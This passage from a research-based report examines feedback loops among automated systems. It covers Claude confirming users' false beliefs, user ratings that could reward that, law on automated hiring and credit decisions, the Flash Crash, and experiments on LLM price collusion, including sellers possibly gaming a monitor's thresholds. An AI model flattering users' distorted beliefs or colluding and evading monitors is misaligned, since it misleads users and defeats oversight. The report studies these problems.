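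These rates are low, but they can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if the same rate applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. They think their rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, because a user may never notice the harm or return to mention it.

The ratings could also be too high, since even a few mistakes matter when events are this rare. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except severe, so this agreement is weak evidence that the severe rates are accurate. The researchers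 also warn against treating their figures as precise.

### Do user ratings reward disempowerment?

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed doesn't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

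Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs up more often than average. They also did so more often when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, but less often when they regretted their actions. If a developer trains an AI on such ratings, the AI could learn to confirm users' beliefs, creating a retraining loop like the one that reviewers' approvals might create.

Sharma and colleagues tested one link in this loop. Developers often train AI with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used a standard Anthropic preference model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers, which gives the preference model more influence, didn't substantially change the share of chosen answers that were disempowering.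 The preference model therefore didn't strongly encourage the problem on these prompts, but it didn't correct it either. Training directly on users' ratings might have a stronger effect.

A faster loop can form within a conversation. Users asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and they built a more elaborate belief on its answer. Most groups of conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs escalated in this way. The researchers selected only conversations that reached that level, so this doesn't show how often ordinary conversations escalate. Conversations in which users delegated moral judgements or decisions mostly stayed at the same level throughout.

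### From present loops to the long run

None of this directly measures whether people can steer institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection. People who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, even if their work reflects their own values less. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it. The data don't test this, because they cover single conversations, not what happens at users' workplaces. Sharma and colleagues also describe this long-run scenario as more permanent and structural than the harm they measured.

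The loops in hiring, pricing and insurance partly support the premise about competition. Employers with thousands of applicants use software to save recruiters' time, and Cigna's quick refusals cost far less than a proper review. But automation doesn't always take over. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout after few merchants adopted it, and the Jobindex recruiters still did much of the searching themselves.

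These cases are much weaker evidence of what happens when institutions stop needing people. The employers still wanted workers, the landlords still needed tenants, and the social media platforms still needed users. If some of them treated people badly anyway, then being needed gives people only limited protection, but we can't tell from these cases how much worse the treatment would become without it.

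The same problem limits the evidence from reversals. The British government dropped its visa tool, Australia repaid Robodebt debts, and an American court approved limits on RealPage's software. People could therefore still change these systems through courts and governments, but institutions depended on their work, taxes and votes at the time. These cases can't show that people would keep this power without that dependence.

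Comparing governments that already depend on their citizens to different degrees, such as those funded mainly by oil and those funded mainly by taxes on wages, could help answer the question. Such governments differ in many other ways, so following the same institutions for years as they automate would be more informative. The argument would be weakened if residents could still change an institution's priorities as easily after its staff shrank. Evidence that residents lost influence as staff numbers fell would support it, especially if later attempts to restore that influence failed.

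## What does the law require of automated decisions?

Most laws on automated decisions give a person rights over one decision that one organisation made about her. She may be entitled to a warning that software is involved, an explanation of the result or a review by a person. Her rights depend on where she lives and how large a part the software played.

### The European Union and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

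The word "solely" leaves a gap. Suppose a credit agency calculates credit scores, and a bank employee rejects everyone with a low score. The bank can argue that a person made the decision, and the agency can argue that it only supplied a number. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

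The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for an employer. A court would first have to decide how heavily the employer relied on the score, and whether the company was responsible for the scoring or only followed the employer's instructions.

In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the check had used their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

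The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI systems. Most systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Employers and lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties make effective review possible but don't guarantee that a reviewer will catch mistakes.

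The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get human intervention. These duties apply if no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO found that many employers probably think, wrongly, that their tools only support decisions, so they may not realise that they have these duties.

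### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so rejected applicants rely mainly on discrimination law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, they can challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but individuals can still sue.

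*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the best-known case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

Federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

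Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the employer is responsible, not the spreadsheet's maker. Software that only recommends candidates is harder to classify. Chang argues that its vendor should count as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday said that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools look only at job qualifications.

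In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she allowed most of an amended complaint to go ahead. She had not certified a class by November, although ITPro describes the June ruling as approval for a class action.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge not to certify a class action and to break up the group that had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The case concerns three features that each employer can choose to switch on. Workday argues that there is no evidence the software scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

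That comparison shows why a quick rejection is weak evidence that an employer used AI. An employer could reject someone within minutes using a simple rule, such as a required licence. The comparison doesn't show that the features made no difference. Most applications fail anyway, so measuring the features' effect would require comparing how often each group of employers rejected similar applicants.

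According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs answer that Workday used the same screening architecture for all its customers, so the court can decide once whether that architecture disadvantages protected groups. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. She has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

The age claim could also fail on purely legal grounds, regardless of the data. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law. A 2017 decision in Lin's district held that they can, but a higher court could side with Workday.

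In January 2026, other applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute certain reports about them. Chang suggests that they chose this law because Eightfold's software makes recommendations to recruiters and doesn't reject anyone itself.

### State and city rules

**New York City.** Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent bias audit done within the year before they use certain automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. It doesn't set a score that a tool must reach. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but notes that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller criticised enforcement. A bias audit that pools many jobs can hide disparities in some of them, as the pymetrics data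 showed.

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Discrimination itself is still illegal. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

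Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that "materially influences" important decisions, for example by scoring or ranking people. Organisations must give notice that they use such software. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the software's role. The person affected can then ask how to correct their data, and can have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

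Colorado defines that review more carefully than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the original evidence and not simply accept the software's output. But the law excludes product recommendations, search and content moderation, so it doesn't cover most recommender systems. Most of its duties also don't apply to organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, including health insurers, so those duties probably wouldn't apply to a refusal like Cigna's.

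Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, organisations usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, based on 0.4 of a full-time job.

Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional hiring function on the employer's behalf, even through an automated system. This gives applicants a clearer basis for suing a vendor. From January 2027, separate rules from the state's privacy agency will require many businesses to give notice if they use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions.

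In September 2026, California also banned employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, from 1 July 2027 an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the person can't, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The worker must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used. The law doesn't cover hiring.

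### One rejected applicant

Suppose a vendor's software gives an applicant 45 out of 100, and the employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 50. Nobody reads her CV. The table shows her main rights under the rules described above, including those that start in January 2027.

| Place | What must she be told? | Who must review the case? | Whom can she sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | That the decision was automated and, if she asks, how the software used her data | Someone at the employer, if she asks | The employer, and possibly the vendor |
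| UK | That the employer made the decision automatically | Someone at the employer, if she asks | The employer |
| Colorado | That software was involved and, within 30 days, what part it played | A trained reviewer, if she asks and it is commercially reasonable | The employer or vendor, for discrimination |
| New York City | Before the assessment, that the employer uses an automated tool | Nobody | The employer, and possibly the vendor, for discrimination |
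| California | That the employer uses such software, if the privacy rules cover it | Usually nobody | The employer or a vendor acting as its agent, for discrimination |
| US federal law | Usually nothing | Nobody | The employer, and possibly the vendor, for discrimination |

In the EU, she could also argue that the decision was unlawful from the start, because the employer had no contract, law or consent that allowed it.

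In the United States, a job applicant with a low score may have a discrimination claim if the software marked her down in a way that disadvantages women or older people, but probably not if it just misread the dates on her CV. Colorado's new law would let her correct the dates and ask for a review, but she couldn't sue under it if the employer ignored her.

If a recruiter glances at an applicant's automated score before rejecting her, an employer in the EU or UK may argue that the decision was not solely automated. She would then have to show that the recruiter's involvement was a formality. Colorado's law would still apply, because the score influenced the outcome. Colorado's law therefore covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, but it gives people weaker ways to enforce their rights.

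### Harm between systems

All these rights concern one decision at a time. Some of the harms in closed loops and shared software arise only when several decisions combine, and these harms can occur even if every system passes its own audit.

Suppose four employers each accept 60% of men and 60% of women. An auditor who compares the pass rates at each employer finds perfect equality. But suppose the four decisions are independent for men, while for women every employer rejects the same people:

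men rejected by all four: 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%

women rejected by all four: 40%

Women are about 16 times as likely to be shut out completely. The example is extreme, but no audit of a single employer could detect even this difference. Explanations from every employer wouldn't reveal it either, because each explanation would cover only one employer's decision.

A group lawsuit like Mobley's could address part of this problem. If many employers use the same software, a court can examine the vendor's effect on applicants across all of them. But the plaintiffs must show that the software disadvantaged a protected group. Someone whom every employer rejects because of an unusual but harmless feature of her CV has no such claim. A case against one vendor also wouldn't cover harm from several vendors' products happening to reject the same people.

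Discrimination law may also limit part of a loop in which rejected applicants stay unemployed longer and are then rejected for it. According to ITPro, Lin allowed a claim that Workday's software uses signs such as gaps in employment history, which could disadvantage people with disabilities or illnesses. The claim might stop the software from counting a gap against them, including one that earlier rejections lengthened. It wouldn't help a healthy applicant with the same gap, or make the earlier employers responsible for its length.

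The AI Act comes closest to addressing loops directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as happens in a retraining loop. Article 72 requires developers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems, which could cover an interaction loop.

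These provisions have limits too. A developer can monitor its own customers but usually can't see a rival's data. Article 72 requires analysis but doesn't specify who must act if two systems that each work properly cause harm together. Ordinary pricing software isn't on the high-risk list, so neither article would cover the two booksellers' programs, and antitrust law probably wouldn't either.

Under Colorado's liability rules, a court in a discrimination case divides responsibility between the software's developer and the organisation that used it, according to their relative fault. This works if one of them made a mistake, but if the harm comes from a combination of reasonable choices by ten companies, there may be no fault to divide.

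### Should there be more duties?

Supporters of stronger laws point out that people can't enforce rights they don't know about. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who think there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know that employers use it. Reed Smith reports that when Colorado was debating its new law, critics wanted broader disclosure and a right for individuals to sue, because the attorney general had limited resources. The final law didn't create a right to sue.

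Private lawsuits can be slow, though. More than three and a half years after Mobley sued, the court still hadn't decided whether the software discriminated. A right to sue might be most useful for simple violations, such as a missing explanation, which a court could confirm without analysing millions of applications.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's ban on letting AI alone decide to fire a worker because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring. He said it would have required businesses to give notice if they used "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports.

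The amount of work a law creates for companies depends on what it requires. The average position in the pymetrics data had about 1,005 rejected applications. If 5% of those applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 17 hours. That may be reasonable for a large company but difficult for a small one, and Colorado's "commercially reasonable" condition could excuse both if courts and the attorney general read it generously. Newsom's objection is also weaker against a law like Colorado's, which excludes spell-checkers, calculators and routine scheduling.

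Chang argues that liability would not cripple software vendors, because staffing agencies have survived similar liability for decades and vendors can agree with employers by contract on who pays. But Colorado generally voids contract terms that make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discrimination. This gives each company a stronger reason to prevent discrimination, but it could also lead vendors to raise prices or avoid small customers.

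The case for new duties is strongest where existing ones can't work. A large vendor could count how many applicants its software rejects at every employer they apply to, which no applicant or employer could do. A legal duty to count these rejections and investigate the results would cover harm that single-employer audits miss. The duty shouldn't automatically forbid such rejections, because some people apply only for jobs they can't do. Extending it across vendors would be harder, since competitors would have to share personal and commercial data, and regulators would need to stop them from using it for anything else.

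## How can a harmful loop be found and stopped?

Developers and auditors usually test one system at a time, which can miss a harmful loop. Suppose someone had tested the two Amazon booksellers' programs separately, holding the other seller's price at $100. One program would have set its price at $99.83 and the other at $127.06, and neither would have changed its price again. The prices keep rising only when the programs run together.

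Testing systems together takes much more work, because *n* systems have *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, or 45 for 10 systems and 190 for 20. Testing every pair can still miss a loop. Suppose seller A's program follows seller B's price, B's follows C's, and C's follows A's. The loop forms only when all three programs run together. Testing groups of three could find it, but 20 systems have 1,140 such groups.

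Most of these groups will never interact, but a tester may not know which ones will. Chiodo and Müller call the harm from such an interaction an "algorithmic collision". In one of their examples, two self-driving cars from different manufacturers approach each other and crash because one veers to its left and the other to its right. Either move might have avoided a car that kept going straight.

Researchers have proposed a register of important systems that records who controls each one, where it operates and how it behaves. They calculate that registering 10% of systems would reduce the number of invisible interactions by 19%. But this counts an interaction as visible even if only one of the two systems is registered. If two of 20 systems are registered, 37 of the 190 possible pairs include at least one of them, but only one pair includes both. Even if 14 are registered, both systems are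 registered in only 91 pairs, or 48%.

Stopping one system is often enough to break a loop between two, so automatic shut-offs can help even if only some systems have them. If 14 out of 20 systems had a reliable shut-off, 175 of the 190 possible pairs (92%) would include at least one system with a shut-off.

Chiodo and Müller doubt that human monitoring can replace such mechanisms. If the booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second, a $20 book would have cost over $2 million in less than five seconds. An automatic stop can help with loops this fast. Slow loops require better records, because people may fail to notice them. For example, when developers train generative AI on other AI systems' output, the new systems can become less varied and less coherent. Researchers identified this problem, known as model collapse, only in 2024, after AI-written text had already spread online.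 People can also get used to a gradual change, such as a feed that slowly becomes more distressing.

### The Flash Crash

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and share markets, wrote the main official account of the crash on 6 May 2010, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's findings and analyses the trading records in more detail.

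At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They then traded contracts rapidly among themselves, which the official report called "hot-potato" trading (Mother Jones, 2010). This raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. Because the selling program based its pace on volume, it could then sell faster.

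A simplified calculation shows when this selling could keep growing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, including the first sale. For each one sold, the program then sells another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09*k*. The extra selling fades if each contract changes hands five times, which gives a gain of 0.45, but grows if each changes hands 12 times, which gives a gain of 1.08.

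By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in about 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The program still had more than half of its contracts to sell when the pause began, so the size of the order can't fully explain the fall.

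The pause did not protect every market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* notes that the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse, partly by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders, but did not cause it. Accounts of the trigger differ. The official report found no market manipulation, while Chiodo and Müller partly blame a trader who placed large orders that he planned to cancel. The five-second pause didn't depend on knowing the trigger. The price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed, though one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

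### Circuit breakers and their side effects

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far. After the Flash Crash, American regulators and exchanges tried out a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. A separate, market-wide breaker halts all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%.

During a trading halt, programs can't react to each other's trades, and buyers have time to return. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that traders can't gain by being a fraction of a second faster.

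A circuit breaker can also create a loop. If the market has fallen 6%, investors who expect a halt at 7% may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the market closer to the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites a study of the Tehran stock exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the effect than other investors did.

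The best-known failure of a market circuit breaker happened in China in January 2016. The new breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes at the first threshold and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The market crossed both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and China then suspended the breaker. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments to new information and contributed to volatility. The length of the second halt may have contributed, since investors have more reason to rush to trade if they might otherwise have to wait until the next day.

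The American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the evidence on those halts is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that right after trading resumed, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. WFE found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders held back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. But WFE is the trade body for the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, so it isn't a neutral source.

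The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they approached the circuit breaker's threshold. This fits a magnet effect, but a crash can also speed up for other reasons. To tell whether the breaker sped up the fall, researchers would need to know how prices would have moved without it. In Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), a source at a European exchange said that halts for individual shares had worked well, but that market-wide halts could increase uncertainty.

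A company can also install a breaker on its own software. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes because a technician had not copied new code to one of its servers. The software didn't record completed orders as complete, so it kept placing them. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a shut-off at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved the company, which was trading about $29 million a minute. A limit that low might also interrupt a large firm's ordinary business.

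The Knight case also shows that cutting a feedback path can be dangerous. The accident happened because the software did not receive the record of completed orders, the feedback that should have made it stop.

### Why hiring and rents have no similar pause

A stock exchange can halt trading because every order on it passes through its computers, it can see prices change within seconds, and it has the authority to stop everyone at once. Hiring has no equivalent of an exchange. Employers make their decisions separately, and no single number would show that something had gone wrong. A halt would also hurt the people it was meant to protect, because applicants can't get a job while hiring is paused.

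Landlords set rents one apartment at a time, often for a year. A 10% rise in a neighbourhood's rents could be due to coordination or to a new employer nearby. A software company could pause its own recommendations, but it might lose customers. The RealPage settlement limits the use of competitors' data instead of imposing a pause.

These loops are usually slow enough for people to step in. A rent-setting program could return to manual approval whenever its recommended rents rose faster than local costs and vacancy rates could explain. An employer could keep using its old screening model until someone had compared it with the retrained one. Leasing and hiring could continue in the meantime.

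### Approving some rejected applicants at random

In a retraining loop, an organisation can keep its data informative by making a few decisions at random. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year and rejects 4,000. It then approves a random 2% of the rejected applicants, or 80 people. Each borrows $5,000. A default costs the lender $3,000, and a repaid loan earns it $500. If 30% of the 80 default, the result is:

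24 × $3,000 − 56 × $500 = $44,000 net cost

This is about $7 for each of the 6,000 loans the lender would have made anyway. When the lender retrains its model, it should count each of the 80 results 50 times so that they represent all 4,000 rejected applicants. Otherwise, they would make up only about 1% of the training data, although the lender rejected 40% of applicants.

The lender breaks even when one borrower in seven, or about 14%, defaults. With 24 defaults among 80 loans, the true rate for rejected applicants could plausibly be from 20% to 41%, so the lender was right on average to reject them. But it may be wrong about some groups. Suppose 400 of the rejected applicants have a default rate of only 8%. Lending to all of them would earn $88,000 a year, twice the cost of the experiment.

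The lender would take time to discover this, because only about eight of the 400 would get a random loan each year, too few to tell an 8% default rate from a 30% one. After five years, the lender would have about 40 results, with around three defaults instead of the 12 it would expect at 30%. It could learn faster by approving more people just below the cut-off, as long as everyone had some chance of a loan and the lender adjusted the weights.

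The main drawback is the harm to the 24 people who default. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but someone who repays $500 might not be able to repay $5,000. The lender may also pay for information that helps its rivals, who can see the new borrowers' repayments in their credit reports.

The Nigerian trial and the platform that accepted everyone for three weeks show that such experiments are feasible, but not how much they improve a model over many rounds of retraining. Random changes are riskier in pricing software, because even a small change can grow if the loop gain is above 1.

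### Using different vendors

Employers that use different vendors can prevent one tool's mistakes from excluding the same person everywhere. Suppose each tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and each applicant tries four employers. The table shows how many qualified applicants all four would reject.

| Tools used by the four employers | If mistakes are independent | If half of each tool's mistakes are shared |
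|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two, each at two employers | 4% | 11% |
| Four | 0.2% | 10% |

If the tools make independent mistakes, adding a second tool brings most of the benefit. If they share half of their mistakes, the figure stays at 10% or higher no matter how many vendors are used. Vendors may share mistakes because they train on similar data or build on the same LLM. Even different LLMs can share a preference for AI-written résumés. An employer should therefore compare the tools' decisions on the same applicants before assuming a second vendor adds variety.

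The hiring evidence doesn't yet show how much diversity would help. Among pymetrics clients, applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. This was not the case in the Fortune 500 experiment, whose invented applicants were all similarly qualified.

Diversifying can also put an employer at a disadvantage. In the earlier example with two employers and one outstanding candidate, an employer that switches from the shared software to its own recruiter lowers its chance of hiring her from 35% to 32.5%. Its rival's chance rises from 35% to 52.5%, so the chance that one of them hires her rises from 70% to 85%. Employers may therefore need a subsidy or a rule before they diversify. If they adopt a much less accurate tool just to be different, applicants could be worse off.

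Having rivals use different models is a less promising remedy for collusion, because they can still react to each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion between pairs of LLM sellers from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Without rules against collusion, the three pairs with different models averaged about 3.2 and the three with the same model about 3.0. Using a wider variety of models also makes interactions harder to test, since there are more pairs of programs to check.

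### Making collusion unprofitable

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested whether enforcement could prevent collusion. They used a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two LLM sellers offered the same two products and could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product. The researchers compared how much the sellers specialised with the level they would expect from competing sellers, and ran each set of rules 90 times.

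| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written instruction not to collude | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written instruction had no reliable effect. For two sellers using GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion rating was higher with the instruction (3.6) than without it (2.9).

With enforcement, a separate program monitored the sellers' output for signs of collusion. It gave warnings first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a seller, and sellers that returned to competing could earn relief from fines. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. Collusion therefore fell because the program often penalized sellers, not just because they knew the rules.

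A penalty should deter a profit-seeking company if:

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If colluding earns a company an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty must be at least $400 to offset the gain on average. An instruction not to collude, with no penalty attached, doesn't change the company's profit from colluding.

The result is promising, but the monitoring program looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. The sellers could have learned to avoid those patterns and kept prices high in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might learn to game fixed thresholds. The sellers' total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for part of the drop.

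Garra tested other remedies in the LLM pricing market, with seven runs for each. His index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It averaged 0.57 with the profit-focused instructions. A warning that the market was monitored lowered it to 0.24, and a penalty for high prices lowered it to 0.08. The sellers were shown their reduced profits but not the penalty formula. Adding a third seller that charged random prices near the old competitive level lowered the index to −0.37, which means prices were below the competitive level for that market.

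The warning seems to have worked better here than the written instruction did in the Cournot market, although seven runs with one LLM are too few to be sure. The third seller had the largest effect, but prices usually fall when another competitor enters. A regulator would also have to pay for a real business with products, and prices that stay too low could drive out honest sellers.

Penalties are harder to set in a real market. Both experiments used a known demand formula, so the researchers could calculate what competing sellers would do. A regulator would have to estimate that. If the regulator missed a rise in costs, it could fine companies for a justified price increase, and some might stop selling the product.

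### What an audit of a loop would record

An audit of a loop would have to follow several systems over time. The table shows the main records it would need.

| What to record | What it could reveal | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and models that companies share | Why their decisions are similar | Vendors and data suppliers |
| Each system's response to a rival's change | Whether there is an interaction loop | The companies, and sometimes a platform |
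| Results for the same person or product across companies | Harm that no single company can see | A shared vendor, for its own clients |
| Results of a small, deliberate change | The loop gain | Whoever can change a system's output |

To estimate the gain, an auditor could raise one program's price by $10 for a day. Suppose the rival's program responds by charging $6 more, and the first program's next price is then $4 higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain is $4 divided by $10, or 0.4, so the effect should shrink to $1.60 after another round.

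One test isn't enough, because the auditor can't see what the price would otherwise have been. If prices normally vary by about $20 from day to day, that variation would hide a $4 effect in a single test. Averaging 400 separate tests would reduce the typical error to about $1. The auditor should also choose the test days at random, and should keep the changes small because customers pay the altered prices.

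A strong reaction to rivals doesn't by itself prove harm. In Garra's experiment without any remedies, when a rival's price changed by $1, a seller's next price changed by about 17 cents with the instructions that led to lower prices and about 8 cents with the profit-focused ones. An auditor therefore needs to measure prices and profits as well as reactions.

Detailed trading records let Kirilenko and colleagues distinguish the high-frequency traders' role in the Flash Crash from the large seller's. The records showed the account behind every E-mini trade, the second it took place and the order of trades within that second. But after they published their first results, the CFTC ended academic access to the data, and they couldn't directly estimate the costs that high-frequency traders imposed on slower ones.

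In hiring, the vendor has the scores, the employers know how the people they hired performed, and only the applicants know everywhere they applied. An auditor would need permission to link these records, and would have to protect applicants from employers who might use an earlier rejection against them.

An audit of prices could help competitors collude if it showed them each other's current prices and planned changes. To reduce this risk, an independent auditor could keep the detailed records private and publish only combined results, after a delay. A regulator would still need access to the original data to check the auditor's work.
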